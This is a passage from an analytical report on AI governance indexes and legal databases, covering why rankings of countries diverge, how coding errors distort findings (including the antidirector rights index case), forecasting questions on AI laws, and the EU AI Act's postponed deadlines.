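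| | Oxford Insights, overall (of 195) | Oxford Insights, governance pillar | Global Index on Responsible AI (of 135) | CAIDP (five tiers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 27th | 27th | Tier III |
| China | 8th | 10th | 42nd | Tier IV |
| Japan | 14th | 32nd | 24th | Tier I |
| Netherlands | 4th | 2nd | 5th | Tier I |
| South Africa | 65th | 45th | 77th | – |

The number of countries in each index can't explain China's gap. Only seven countries rank above China in the Oxford Insights ranking, so removing countries from that ranking could not put China lower than 8th.

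Mistakes explain little of the 34-place gap either. When Oxford Insights corrected its December 2025 figures a month later, China fell two places. South Korea rose from 8th to 5th and the Philippines from 49th to 43rd, based on the December ranks that Cruz reported.

The indexes set out to measure different things:

- Iida and colleagues ask "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They answer with 69 indicators in six pillars.
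- Adams and colleagues, who compile the Global Index, ask whether governments protect rights and the people most exposed to harm from AI.
- CAIDP rates how well a country's AI policies and practices match democratic values.
- The OECD.AI Index checks countries against the OECD's own Recommendation in five areas: policy environment, infrastructure, research, jobs and skills, and international cooperation.
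- Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures how much AI activity a country has, using data on research, investment, talent and computing power.

The Stanford tool lets users choose their own weights, and the ranking changes even if they only switch from totals to figures per head. According to AIgazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete*, the United States leads on totals by a wide margin, with Japan at 16.04. Per head, Luxembourg (46.84) and Singapore (43.72) are well ahead of the United States (27.29). An investor looking for the largest market and a minister from a small country would reasonably want different rankings.

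### Where the largest gaps come from

The gap between the United States' two rankings is the easiest to explain. The United States has the highest Oxford Insights scores for AI infrastructure (91.77) and for development and diffusion (88.16). The Global Index has no equivalent of either pillar, because a country's data centres and AI companies don't show whether its residents have any protection. On Oxford Insights' governance pillar alone, the United States drops from 1st to 27th, coincidentally the same rank it has in the Global Index.

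Singapore has a similar profile. It ranks 7th overall in the Oxford Insights index, helped by a score of 92.50 for public sector adoption, but only 40th on governance.

The gap between China's two ranks is harder to explain, because China's governance score in the Oxford Insights index is 91.14, well above the American score of 82.50. The Global Index's penalty for harmful government uses of AI accounts for only six of the 34 places between the ranks. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from two differences in what the teams count.

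One reason the two indexes rank China differently is that it does well on infrastructure and development, which the Global Index leaves out. Oxford Insights also seems to give these pillars more weight than the others. A plain average of its six pillar scores would put China 12th and Denmark 5th, but their published ranks are 8th and 11th, so the pillars can't have equal weight. China is far ahead of Denmark on infrastructure and development, so those pillars are the most likely to have more.

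The indexes also define "governance" differently. Iida and colleagues look for clear principles that a government promotes through its own practices, and for an environment that helps organisations comply. A state that issues many rules and has a powerful regulator will score well on these criteria. The Global Index covers specific topics, such as labour protections and access to redress, and China gets only about half the points for policy.

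The two indexes differ even more on South Africa. Its governance score in the Oxford Insights index is 76.58, almost level with Singapore's, while its policy score in the Global Index is 10.81. The country's fairly strong institutions probably raise its Oxford Insights governance score, but they can't make up for its lack of AI documents in the Global Index's policy score.

A country's rank can also change because an index starts measuring something different. China ranked 23rd in Oxford Insights' 2024 edition. That edition asked how ready governments were to use AI in public services, and it used 40 indicators, according to *Data Critique*, a page hosted by UCLA. Iida and colleagues then broadened the question to cover benefits to the public generally, and China rose to 8th. Its weakest pillar in the new edition is public sector adoption, the one closest to the old question, where it scored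 49.02, below Kenya's 62.14. Iida and colleagues attribute China's rise to growing evidence of its strength, which may be partly right, but the new pillars must have helped too.

### Values inside the categories

Each team's categories reflect its view of what a good government does about AI. For example, seven of CAIDP's 12 metrics, as Rotenberg lists them, concern whether a government has endorsed or implemented an international text, such as the OECD principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the Council of Europe's AI treaty. (The list includes public participation twice, presumably by mistake.) Rotenberg says a country that excludes civil society can't reach Tier I.

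Japan's Tier I place makes sense under these metrics because the country led the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and signed the treaty. The United States also signed the treaty, but CAIDP downgraded it to Tier III. Rotenberg cites its withdrawal from 66 international organisations and the repeal of President Biden's executive order, among other reasons. None of these reduces American data centre capacity, so the United States can fall in one index and stay first in the other.

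People who think AI should mainly bring growth and better services will find CAIDP's list oddly focused on diplomacy, while people who fear state surveillance will find it odd that Saudi Arabia scores higher than Switzerland on the Oxford Insights governance pillar (93.21 to 89.20). More careful coding won't settle this disagreement, because these people differ on what matters in AI policy.

A horizontal law, such as the EU AI Act, covers AI across the economy. A sectoral approach relies on separate rules for areas such as credit, hiring or medical devices. According to the taxonomy paper *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, horizontal rules give broad and uniform protection but may adapt slowly, while sectoral rules adapt more easily but their enforcement can be patchy and their protection weak.

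An index has to decide whether a country that chooses the sectoral approach loses points. Iida and colleagues try not to take sides and accept both legal frameworks and softer programmes as ways to reach the same goals. Schwab and colleagues, who mapped AI rules in 20 middle-power jurisdictions, do take a side in one of their scores. They grade horizontal AI legislation on this scale:

| Stage of horizontal AI law | Score |
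|---|---|
| Full enforcement | 10 |
| Partial enforcement | 8 |
| Adopted | 6 |
| Pending | 4 |
| Indicated | 2 |
| None | 0 |

A government can get 4 points for years for a bill that never passes, while one that deliberately leaves AI to its existing financial and medical regulators gets 0, even if those regulators are strict. The scoring gives no credit for relying on existing regulators, although the study itself found that four in five of the bodies governing general-purpose AI had mandates that predate it.

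Sources differ in how they treat Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which died without passing. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* profiles the bill alongside the EU AI Act as one of five leading frameworks. Rotenberg puts Canada in Tier I and lists the bill as a strength "in progress" on one slide and as failed on another. On Schwab and colleagues' scale, Canada would presumably score 0 or 2.

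Governments also choose between "ex ante" rules, which require steps such as impact assessments or registration before a system reaches the public, and "ex post" rules, which let regulators or injured people act after harm occurs, through fines or lawsuits. The United States has traditionally relied on ex post rules. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* notes that the weakness of this approach is that a victim usually has to prove fault and causation, and opaque AI systems make both difficult.

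Ex ante duties tend to appear in new texts about AI, while liability usually comes from older general law that most collections leave out. So a team is likely to give more credit to governments that regulate before release, even if it has no preference between the two approaches.

### What a profile keeps

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes each instrument on eleven dimensions without giving a total score. The dimensions are adoption status, novelty, maturity of the surrounding digital law, reach, enforcement, sanctions, operationalisation (standards, audits and technical staff), international cooperation, stakeholder consultation, regulatory approach, and whether the rules target a technology or its uses. The instruments it covers include the EU AI Act and China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI.

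| | EU AI Act | China's interim measures |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first draft to adoption | About three years | Three months |
| Enforcer | A new AI Office, plus existing authorities | The existing internet regulator |
| Regulatory sandboxes (supervised testing) | At least one per member state | None |
| Heaviest sanctions listed | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Penalties under other laws, suspension of the service |
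| Civil society's role in drafting | Consulted, but with unclear effect | None known |
| Duties before release | High | High |
| Duties or remedies after release | Medium | High |
| Target | Risky uses and general-purpose models | Mainly generative AI services |

A rank would hide nearly all of this. To rank the EU and China, somebody would have to decide whether three months of drafting is admirably or suspiciously quick, and how many points for consultation would make up for it. With the profile, readers can make these decisions themselves. A company planning a launch can look at the sanctions, and a campaign group can look at who took part in the drafting.

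But the cells of a profile are still codes, and some are doubtful. The paper calls the interim measures a "law", although they are a departmental rule. It says that Chinese providers submit a safety assessment before they get a licence, which treats China's filing procedure as licensing, although that is disputed. According to its entry on third-party audits, the AI Act doesn't explicitly mention them, but its entry on auditing quotes the Act's rule that notified bodies, which are third parties, must carry out periodic audits.

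The "high" for China after release is also questionable. The paper defines the ex post approach as retrospective assessment and legal remedies, including the right to sue. It rates China "high" because providers have to monitor for misuse and prevent it, but that is closer to a continuing duty on companies than to a remedy for victims. China and Europe are also both rated "high" before release, so that column doesn't distinguish a Chinese test for forbidden content from a European check on a medical device.

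The paper says it included only elements that people can assess "without excessive discretion". The researchers met regularly to settle discrepancies and consulted outside experts, but the paper gives no figure for how closely their assessments agreed, which the profiles need as much as any index does.

The profiles also describe individual legal instruments, which may no longer be in force. The American profile, for example, covers Biden's executive order, which has been revoked. The paper includes this caveat, but anyone who copies the column into a table headed "United States" will lose it.

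### Indexes built from other indexes

Some index makers build their scores partly from other people's scores, which is common in the field and saves a great deal of work. The Global Index does this, and Adeleke and colleagues list several composite indicators among its outside data. But each borrowed score reflects its maker's judgments, which are hard to see in the new total.

Schwab and colleagues publish enough detail to trace this. Before mapping the laws, they scored 19 of their 20 jurisdictions (all but the EU itself) on six equally weighted clusters, such as defence and general economic influence. The cluster on democracy and AI governance infrastructure is the average of up to seven inputs:

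- the status of the country's AI regulatory body, from 0 to 10
- horizontal AI legislation, on the scale above
- CAIDP's index
- the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index
- Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index
- the country's Oxford Insights rank
- the CORDA Democratic AI-Readiness Index

Five of the seven are other organisations' indexes, and some of them cover the same facts as the team's own scores. A country with an independent AI agency can gain from the regulatory body score and again from CAIDP's metric for such agencies. Joining international AI initiatives counts in a separate cluster, and again through CAIDP's treaty metrics and Oxford Insights' policy capacity pillar, which includes international cooperation.

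For EU members, the team takes the higher of the national and EU scores for horizontal law, so that no country gets credit twice for the AI Act. But the Act can still count again through the borrowed scores. Rotenberg, for example, lists "EU AI Act implementation" among the strengths that earned the Netherlands its Tier I place. France and Germany could therefore get credit for the Act in the legislation score, the CAIDP score and probably the Oxford Insights score.

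The same thing happens outside law. Schwab and colleagues count each country's notable AI models using data from the research group Epoch AI, and they include a Stanford vibrancy rank that also draws on Epoch AI's data. They left Stanford's policy pillar out of that rank, which at least keeps out another set of legal judgments.

However, the team used this score only to check that its sample covered a wide range of countries. The results run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, with no gap between neighbouring countries wider than 0.55. With seven inputs in a cluster and six clusters, moving a country from 0 to 10 on horizontal law adds about 0.24 to its total. Such a small effect is harmless when checking a sample, but it would be a serious flaw if somebody published the appendix table as a ranking of middle powers. Someone might be tempted to do that because the table sorts nineteen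 countries from best to worst.

*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) gives more weight to another index's judgments. It compares the United States and China on seven dimensions and gives the United States 68.1 points and China 59.4. One dimension, "Policy & Governance", has a weight of 10% and combines parts of the Oxford Insights index with counts of national and provincial policy documents.

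Suppose a government publishes a national AI strategy, and Oxford Insights' researchers raise the country's score for policy vision as a result. Li and Yin include that higher score in their total and also count the strategy as a document. One researcher's decision about whether the text is a real strategy could therefore affect the total twice, and that one judgment would look like two separate pieces of evidence that agree.

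The policy dimension carries a tenth of the weight but accounts for about 41% of the United States' lead over China. The United States gets 8.9 of the 10 available points and China gets 5.3, a difference of 3.6.

The borrowed score has since changed. Li and Yin presumably used Oxford Insights' 2024 edition or an earlier one, when China ranked much lower. In the current edition, China is ahead of the United States on governance. As a rough test, replacing their policy scores with the current governance pillar scores gives the United States 8.25 points and China 9.11. The American lead shrinks from 8.7 points to about 4.3, with no change in research, investment or models. The test ignores the document counts, so the real figure would differ. Still, anyone who builds an index from borrowed scores needs to state which edition they used and update the index when the source changes.

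Borrowing scores also makes agreement between indexes less informative. If half of a new index is an old index and the other half is unrelated to it, with the same spread of scores, the two indexes will still have a correlation of about 0.71. A reader could easily mistake this for independent confirmation. A simple safeguard is to also publish the total without the borrowed scores.

### Should the indexes agree?

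Index makers can reasonably reply that their rankings differ because they measure different things. Adeleke and colleagues present the Global Index as a complement to indexes of AI capacity and readiness. Most of the rankings would be redundant if they all agreed. Norway, for example, ranks 1st in the Global Index and 10th in the Oxford Insights index, and a Norwegian minister learns more from both results than from either alone.

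Different purposes are a good reason for indexes to have different totals, but a weaker reason for components that share a name to disagree. Oxford Insights' governance pillar puts China ahead of the United States, while Li and Yin's "Policy & Governance" puts the United States far ahead, partly on the basis of Oxford Insights' own earlier work. Different purposes can't fully account for that. The two teams also mean different things by "governance", and readers who compare the two columns aren't warned of this.

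The defence also assumes that people read each ranking as an answer to its own question, but many don't. In December 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in *+14 spots in a year* (2025) that the country had risen to 40th in "the global AI ranking", meaning the Oxford Insights index. The ministry reported a 99.63% level of digitalisation in government services and 92.25% for legislation in line with international standards, but an index score of 99.63 is not a percentage of services. In the corrected edition, Ukraine is 41st, with 80.24 for public sector adoption and 83.00 for governance, though the ministry may have been quoting narrower sub-scores.

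Like readers, the people who build an index can lose track of the question it was meant to answer, so it would be unsurprising if a ministry's press office did too. Iida and colleagues ask about governments and public benefit, but their commentary treats the ranking as a measure of national power. They write that China's place probably understates its "true capabilities", and their evidence includes research papers, chip manufacturing and the performance of Chinese models. China could lead the world in all of these and still do badly at turning AI into benefits for its public.

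So the index makers are partly responsible. They could easily print, beside every rank, the question the index is meant to answer, and give components narrower names, such as "AI rules and principles" instead of "governance". Until they do, anyone comparing two ranks can start with the component scores. Doing so removes the whole gap between 1st and 27th for the United States but leaves China with a gap of 32 places, which comes from the teams' different ideas of what governing AI well means.

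## Can coded laws support forecasts?

People use databases of AI laws to look ahead in three ways, and each needs different data. A company may want to know whether a country will adopt audit rules. An economist may want to know whether audit rules reduce discrimination. A forecaster may have to estimate the probability that Congress will pass a binding AI law by December, and someone must eventually judge whether it did.

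| Use | Data it needs | Most damaging error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting adoption | Dates for every jurisdiction that could have adopted the rule, including those that didn't, and predictors measured beforehand | Missing or irrelevant laws |
| Forecasting effects | What the rule requires, whom it covers and when it applies, plus a separate measure of the outcome | Wrong codes, above all when mistakes differ between groups of countries |
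| Settling a question | One text, one date and a definition fixed in advance | A vague definition |

### Will a jurisdiction adopt a rule?

Political scientists often study policy adoption with an event-history model. The data have one row per jurisdiction per year, with a 0 until the jurisdiction adopts the policy and a 1 in the year it does, after which its rows stop. A regression estimates how the chance of adoption varies with factors such as income and party control. To test for diffusion, the spread of policies between governments, researchers add a variable for whether a neighbour has already adopted the policy.

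Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues fitted such a model to the American states in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. They used a database from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which listed 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of them enacted. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Adoption by a neighbouring state made no significant difference.

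That last result is weak evidence against diffusion. The model has at most 27 adoptions for 15 predictors, or fewer than two per predictor, while a common rule of thumb is about ten. The neighbour coefficient is 0.86 with a standard error of 0.94, so the data fit anything from a neighbour's law cutting the odds of adoption by about 60% to multiplying them by 15. The inflation result has a different problem, because inflation is a single national figure for each year. The data cover about six years, so they contain about six inflation figures, and any other nationwide change in those years could produce the same pattern.

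The list of bills also contains errors. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* reports that nearly 400 of 1,500 bills in the NCSL database had nothing to do with AI. If the same share applied to the 27 enacted bills, about seven would not be AI laws. However, Parinandi and colleagues sorted bills by content and may have caught some of these errors.

In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) used 386 bills, as they stood in October 2025, to try to predict which would pass. Passage rates differed most clearly by subject. Of 114 bills on "responsible governance", such as rules for the government's own operations, 38.6% had passed, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and trust.

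Denford and colleagues' analysis of state characteristics is less useful for forecasting. They look for combinations of six conditions, such as income and the governor's party, that go with an outcome. Six yes/no conditions allow 64 combinations, more than the number of states. Because few bills had passed or failed, they analysed "not passed" and "not failed" instead, and both groups include bills that were still pending. They nevertheless conclude that there are "clear pathways" to passage. They plan to repeat the analysis after the 2026 sessions, which would properly test these pathways if they recorded their predictions beforehand.

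There is even less data for comparisons between countries. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries released AI strategies between 2017 and mid-2025. That is a decent number of countries, but it covers only about nine years, and the countries did not decide independently. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found that national strategies increasingly share an emphasis on research and innovation, and that ethical commitments are becoming a baseline.

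Shared wording doesn't prove that one government copied another. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) notes that similar instruments can also come from similar administrative problems, widely shared norms or a limited vocabulary for describing AI. American state bills also give some reason for caution. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* found that bills reuse a lot of wording within states, where legislators reintroduce the same bill, but found only limited reuse across both states and sessions.

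Whatever the cause, similar countries add less information than their number suggests. Suppose 100 countries fall into ten regional blocs of ten, and the correlation within each bloc is 0.3. The usual formula for the effective sample size is:

countries / (1 + (bloc size − 1) × correlation)

Here it gives 100 / 3.7, or about 27. A researcher who treats these countries as 100 separate cases will greatly overstate the certainty of the results. The EU is an extreme example, since one legislative decision gave 27 countries the same AI Act.

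### How coding errors change an estimated effect

To estimate what a rule does, a researcher regresses an outcome, such as complaints about biased hiring, on a coded feature of the law. Suppose the code contains random error. Its reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between laws:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

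In a regression with one predictor, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by the reliability. At a reliability of 0.65, a true effect of 1.0 appears as 0.65. This shrinkage, called attenuation, happens because some countries have high scores only by mistake, and their outcomes look like those of countries with lower scores. The error also makes the effect harder to detect, so a study needs about 1.5 times as many countries (1/0.65) to have the same chance of finding it.

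A reliability of 0.65 is realistic, since the lawyers who rated systems against the EU AI Act agreed at roughly that level. Agreement is only an approximate guide to reliability in this sense, because coders can share a mistake. Averaging the scores of three independent coders would raise reliability to about 0.85.

Errors in yes/no codes also shrink the estimated difference between countries with and without a rule. If one in three "yes" codes and one in twenty "no" codes are wrong, the estimate falls to 62% of the true difference (0.67 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.62).

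Adding control variables can make the problem worse. Suppose strict AI laws affect an outcome and national income doesn't, but the coded strictness score has a correlation of 0.5 with income. If the score's reliability is 0.65 and the true effect of strictness is 1.0, a regression that controls for income would estimate an effect of 0.53 for strictness and a spurious effect of 0.23 for income (with both variables scaled to the same spread). The spurious effect arises because income helps predict which countries really have strict laws.

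Random error in a single predictor biases its estimated effect in a known direction, but errors that vary by language or region can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that 25 of 50 English-speaking countries and 25 of 50 other countries require audits, and the audits have no effect. Newspapers report an average of ten AI incidents in each English-speaking country and four in each of the others. The coders find all 25 audit laws in English but only 15 of the 25 in other languages. If they code the ten countries whose laws they missed as having no audit requirement, countries coded as requiring audits will average 7.75 reported incidents and the rest 6.5.

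| | English-speaking | Other | Average incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded as requiring audits | 25 | 15 | 7.75 |
| Coded as not requiring audits | 25 | 35 | 6.50 |

Countries with audit laws now appear to average 1.25 more incidents than countries without them, although both rows would average 7 with the correct codes. A larger sample would only make the false result look more certain.

### The antidirector rights index

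The best-known case of this kind is "Law and Finance", a 1998 paper by the economists La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes, Shleifer and Vishny. It scored the company laws of 49 countries, with one point for each of six shareholder protections, such as voting by mail or the right to call a special meeting. The total was named the antidirector rights index. Countries with English-style common law scored higher than civil law countries such as France, and countries with higher scores had larger stock markets and less concentrated company ownership. More than 100 published papers later used the index.

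*'Law and Finance' Revisited* (Spamann 2008) rebuilt the Antidirector Rights Index from the legal texts. The original team had used no lawyers and relied mainly on secondary sources, such as Price Waterhouse business guides. Spamann sent local lawyers a questionnaire, often followed by many rounds of questions, and checked their answers against statutes, cases and legal commentaries. A 15-page protocol set out the coding rules, and a 197-page appendix documented the law behind the codes. Spamann left out three countries for lack of a suitable local lawyer.

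Of the remaining 46 countries, 33 needed a different score, and the correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53. The United States fell from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest.

Vague definitions caused many of the errors. The original paper never made clear whether a right counted if the law required it, provided it by default or only let companies offer it. Austria and Germany had almost identical rules on shareholders' right to buy new shares first, but only Austria got the point. All the countries except Mexico and Pakistan gave minority shareholders some remedy against fundamental changes, yet the original index credited only 24 of the 46. The old and new codes for that item had a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.98 for the percentage of shares needed to call a meeting, which is a number a coder can look up.

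Spamann then reran the main studies with the corrected scores. By then the original team had published its own revised index, so the table shows both.

| Finding with the original index | Spamann's corrected index | Original team's revised index |
|---|---|---|
| Common law countries protect shareholders better | No systematic difference | Holds |
| Better protection goes with less concentrated ownership | Not significant in the larger sample (p = 0.30) | No relationship |
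| Better protection goes with larger stock markets | No significant relationship | Holds |
| Weak protection deepened the 1997 Asian financial crisis | No effect | No support |
| Better protection goes with more efficient use of capital | Holds | Holds |

The ownership result also shows how fragile an estimate from about 40 countries can be. With 39 countries, the corrected index gave an estimate close to the original. Adding Uruguay and Venezuela cut that estimate by almost half.

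The finding on efficient use of capital has its own weakness because its predictor adds the antidirector score to a separate creditor rights score, and Spamann replaced only the antidirector score. A later study corrected the creditor scores for 13 of 47 countries.

If the original errors had been random, correcting them should have made the effects stronger. Most of the effects disappeared instead, which suggests that the errors followed a pattern. Spamann corrected 25 of the 30 civil law scores but only half of the 16 common law ones. This may be partly because coders sometimes recorded what companies did instead of what the law required. German and American law both allowed companies to make shareholders block their shares before a meeting. German companies commonly did this and American companies didn't, so the United States got the point and Germany lost it. A code like that mixes the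 law with the corporate behaviour that the law is supposed to explain.

A later survey by Pagano and Volpin suggests that second-reader checks can miss many errors. They sent local experts the original scores and asked whether the law had changed since. The experts pointed out eight errors without being asked, far fewer than Spamann found. Spamann suspects that they read the vague definitions in whatever way made the existing score correct. It probably also mattered that they were asked to update the scores, not audit them.

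The original researchers published a revised index in *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2008). It adopted most of Spamann's corrections but changed some definitions. For example, a country now loses the point for share blocking only if its law explicitly allows the practice. Spamann objects that this rewards a difference in wording, because a law that gives companies general freedom over their charters also allows share blocking. The revised definition of minority remedies depends on whether shareholders can challenge "unfair" or "oppressive" decisions, and Spamann argues that nobody could replicate that coding without further guidance.

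These objections are convincing, and there is more reason for caution when a team changes its definitions after seeing which results would fail. Spamann (2006), in *On the Insignificance and/or Endogeneity*, says that the new definitions preserve some of the original results but worsen endogeneity, where a predictor partly depends on the outcome or on something that affects both.

The team's stronger defence is a new measure, the "anti-self-dealing index". To build it, Djankov and colleagues asked law firms in 72 countries which rules would apply to one specific transaction in which company insiders enrich themselves at the expense of other shareholders. Because every firm considered the same case, the team did not have to decide which statutes to include. The new index predicts several stock market outcomes and generally works better than the old one. Spamann accepts that it is strongly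 related to stock market size but finds no relationship with ownership concentration. The broad idea that investor protection matters for markets therefore survived the failure of the index that made it famous.

AI indexes have advantages that the 1998 team lacked. The Global Index on Responsible AI, for example, has researchers in each country who read the original documents, and it archives their evidence. But the antidirector index had only six yes/no items, on well-established company law, and was still wrong for 72% of the countries that Spamann checked.

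### Changes in method that look like changes in policy

To tell whether policies changed, researchers need scores that are comparable across years. Adeleke and colleagues warn that differences between the Global Index's 2024 and 2026 scores may reflect changes in the measurement framework as well as in countries' performance.

The revisions show how this could mislead a forecaster. The first edition counted a draft law as a government action, but the second can count it as a framework if evidence shows it was still under discussion or review during the study period. A country that was debating a draft in both periods could therefore appear to have gained a framework without adopting anything. The first edition also gave credit for work by universities and companies, but the second counts only civil society organisations. A country whose evidence came mostly from universities would seem to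 be doing less than before.

Adeleke and colleagues therefore compare only evidence that has an equivalent in both editions, such as whether a framework exists and whether it is enforceable. They matched 14 indicators and reclassified older evidence where definitions had changed. The approach is sound, but it leaves one observed change per country, far too little to estimate a trend.

Other series don't have such a careful link between old and new methods. When the AI Index changed its method in 2026, Russia's running total of AI laws fell, which was an obvious warning because a running total shouldn't fall. A false increase comes with no similar warning. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) has almost the same title as the chart that replaced it, so someone who downloaded both could join them and mistake the rise in Japan's total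 from four to ten for a wave of new legislation.

A regression in *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) may be an example. It uses 60 observations of Oxford Insights readiness scores to compare "coordinated" market economies such as Germany with "liberal" ones such as the United States. The coordinated economies score 4.9 points higher, with a standard error of 3.4, so the data are consistent with anything from a deficit of about two points to a lead of almost 12. In a second version of the model, which includes a linear time trend, scores fall by 1.6 points a year after accounting for income, population and urbanisation. Changes to the index are a more plausible explanation for this than a steady decline in governments' readiness for AI. The first version has a separate term for each year instead of a trend, which removes changes to the index that affect every country equally, but not those that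 favour one type of economy.

### Who decides whether a forecast came true?

Somebody can settle a forecast question by coding one law, without a large dataset, but they have to do it under time pressure and with money or reputations at stake.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* covered AI regulation before 1 January 2026. A qualifying law had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements and specifically target AI. Executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws didn't count. The final crowd forecast was a 1% chance of such a law, and the question resolved as "no".

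One law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, was a borderline case. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and it bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. RAND's list of binding requirements included "prohibited uses or applications of technologies", so a literal reader could have counted the act. But "No" was the better reading, because according to the question's introduction the act did not directly regulate AI systems, and it also covers real photographs, so it is hard to say that it specifically targets AI. The RAND team would decide cases that the criteria didn't settle according to the "spirit" of the question.

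A forecaster in that position has to predict the judge's decision as well as what Congress will do. Someone who was sure the act would pass and saw a 10% chance that RAND would count it should have answered at least 10%. The Brier score squares the gap between the probability and the result, so lower is better. A forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 if the answer is "no" and 0.98 if it is "yes".

Small changes in the criteria make a large difference to the odds. In October 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a federal AI regulation bill passing that year at 1%. It put the chance that a law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models by January 2029 at 25%. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers only 2026, accepts executive orders and stood at 26% partway through the year. The jump from 1% to about 25%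 comes largely from what counts and how much time is allowed, so the three figures can't all be read as "the odds of American AI regulation".

The people running a forecasting question such as "Did US states enact more than 120 AI laws in 2025?" could let a tracker settle it instead of deciding the answer themselves, but trackers disagree.

| Source | Count for 2025 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 150 | Yes |
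| MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 144 | Yes |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* | Roughly 100 | No |

Counts of state AI laws still disagree over longer periods. UC Davis counted 175 laws among bills introduced from 2020 to 2025, while MultiState counted 243 for 2024 and 2025 alone.

A forecasting question that relies on a tracker should therefore name the tracker and its edition or access date, and state what happens if its makers change their method before the deadline. For a question about a single law, it would be better to name two or three lawyers who will judge independently, and to publish in advance how they would treat a few borderline laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would have been a good one to include.

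### The EU deadline that moved

Even a correctly coded law can produce a bad forecast if its dates change. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start at different times. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), as stored by a legal database in January 2025, lists 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and 2 August 2027 for a further part. Anyone using that copy would have predicted that companies with high-risk systems for uses such as hiring would have to comply from August 2026.

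The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

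| Date of snapshot | Start date in law for duties on uses such as hiring | Publicly known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2 August 2026 | No formal proposal to change it |
| Late November 2025 | 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November |
| Mid-May 2026 | 2 August 2026 | A provisional deal on 7 May, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) |
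| Early July 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Approval by Parliament on 16 June and by the Council on 29 June |
| 28 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | The new regulation in force |

A database that recorded only the law in force would have been accurate on every date in the table, but it would have been a poor guide to the law in August 2026 on every date except the last. By May the delay was close to certain, yet a field for the current start date would not have shown it.

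The change also affects research on what the Act does. An economist who compared hiring discrimination in Europe and elsewhere during 2027, using the old date, would treat European employers as subject to duties that hadn't started. The likely result would be an effect near zero, and it would be easy to conclude that the rules don't work. (Some companies may have prepared early, so the true effect need not be exactly zero.)

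A simple code for whether the EU has high-risk rules would stay at "yes" throughout, so it would not record the delay. It would also not record other changes in the same regulation, which banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and softened the duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI.

Databases could limit this problem by recording each duty's start date, when it was last checked, and any formal proposal to change it. That would have alerted users in November 2025, more than eight months before the deadline. An earlier warning would have required information that isn't in the text of the law, such as whether the standards and national authorities that the Act depends on were ready.

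## What can an index prove in a policy argument?

Lobbyists, campaigners and ministers cite counts and rankings of AI laws to win arguments. The number is often roughly right but doesn't support the conclusion. The best-documented case is the claim that American states have proposed about 1,000 AI bills. Supporters of federal preemption (a national law that overrides state law) repeated it through 2025 and 2026.

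### A thousand state bills

In March 2025, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) put the number of pending state AI bills at more than 781. On 9 May, Frazier and Thierer's *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) reported that lawmakers had introduced 1,000 in just over four months, and urged Congress to preempt the states or at least pause new state rules. A ten-year moratorium reached the Senate that summer in a budget bill. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Center for American Progress (2025).

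People kept using the number after the defeat. In September, Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*, told a House subcommittee that more than 1,000 bills were "already pending", citing the May article. Many of those bills had already passed or failed by then, although some states let bills carry over into a second year. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the bills as "creating a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements", although a bill creates no rules unless it passes. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was more careful and gave separate figures for bills (more than 1,200) and enacted measures (over 100), according to a report on Webull.

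Nobody invented the figure. The National Conference of State Legislatures listed 1,033 AI-related bills for 2025, and other trackers came close to that. But trackers with narrower rules found far fewer:

- MultiState, a company that follows legislation for clients, gives its final 2025 totals in MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Its definition covers study committees, education budgets, self-driving cars and facial recognition.
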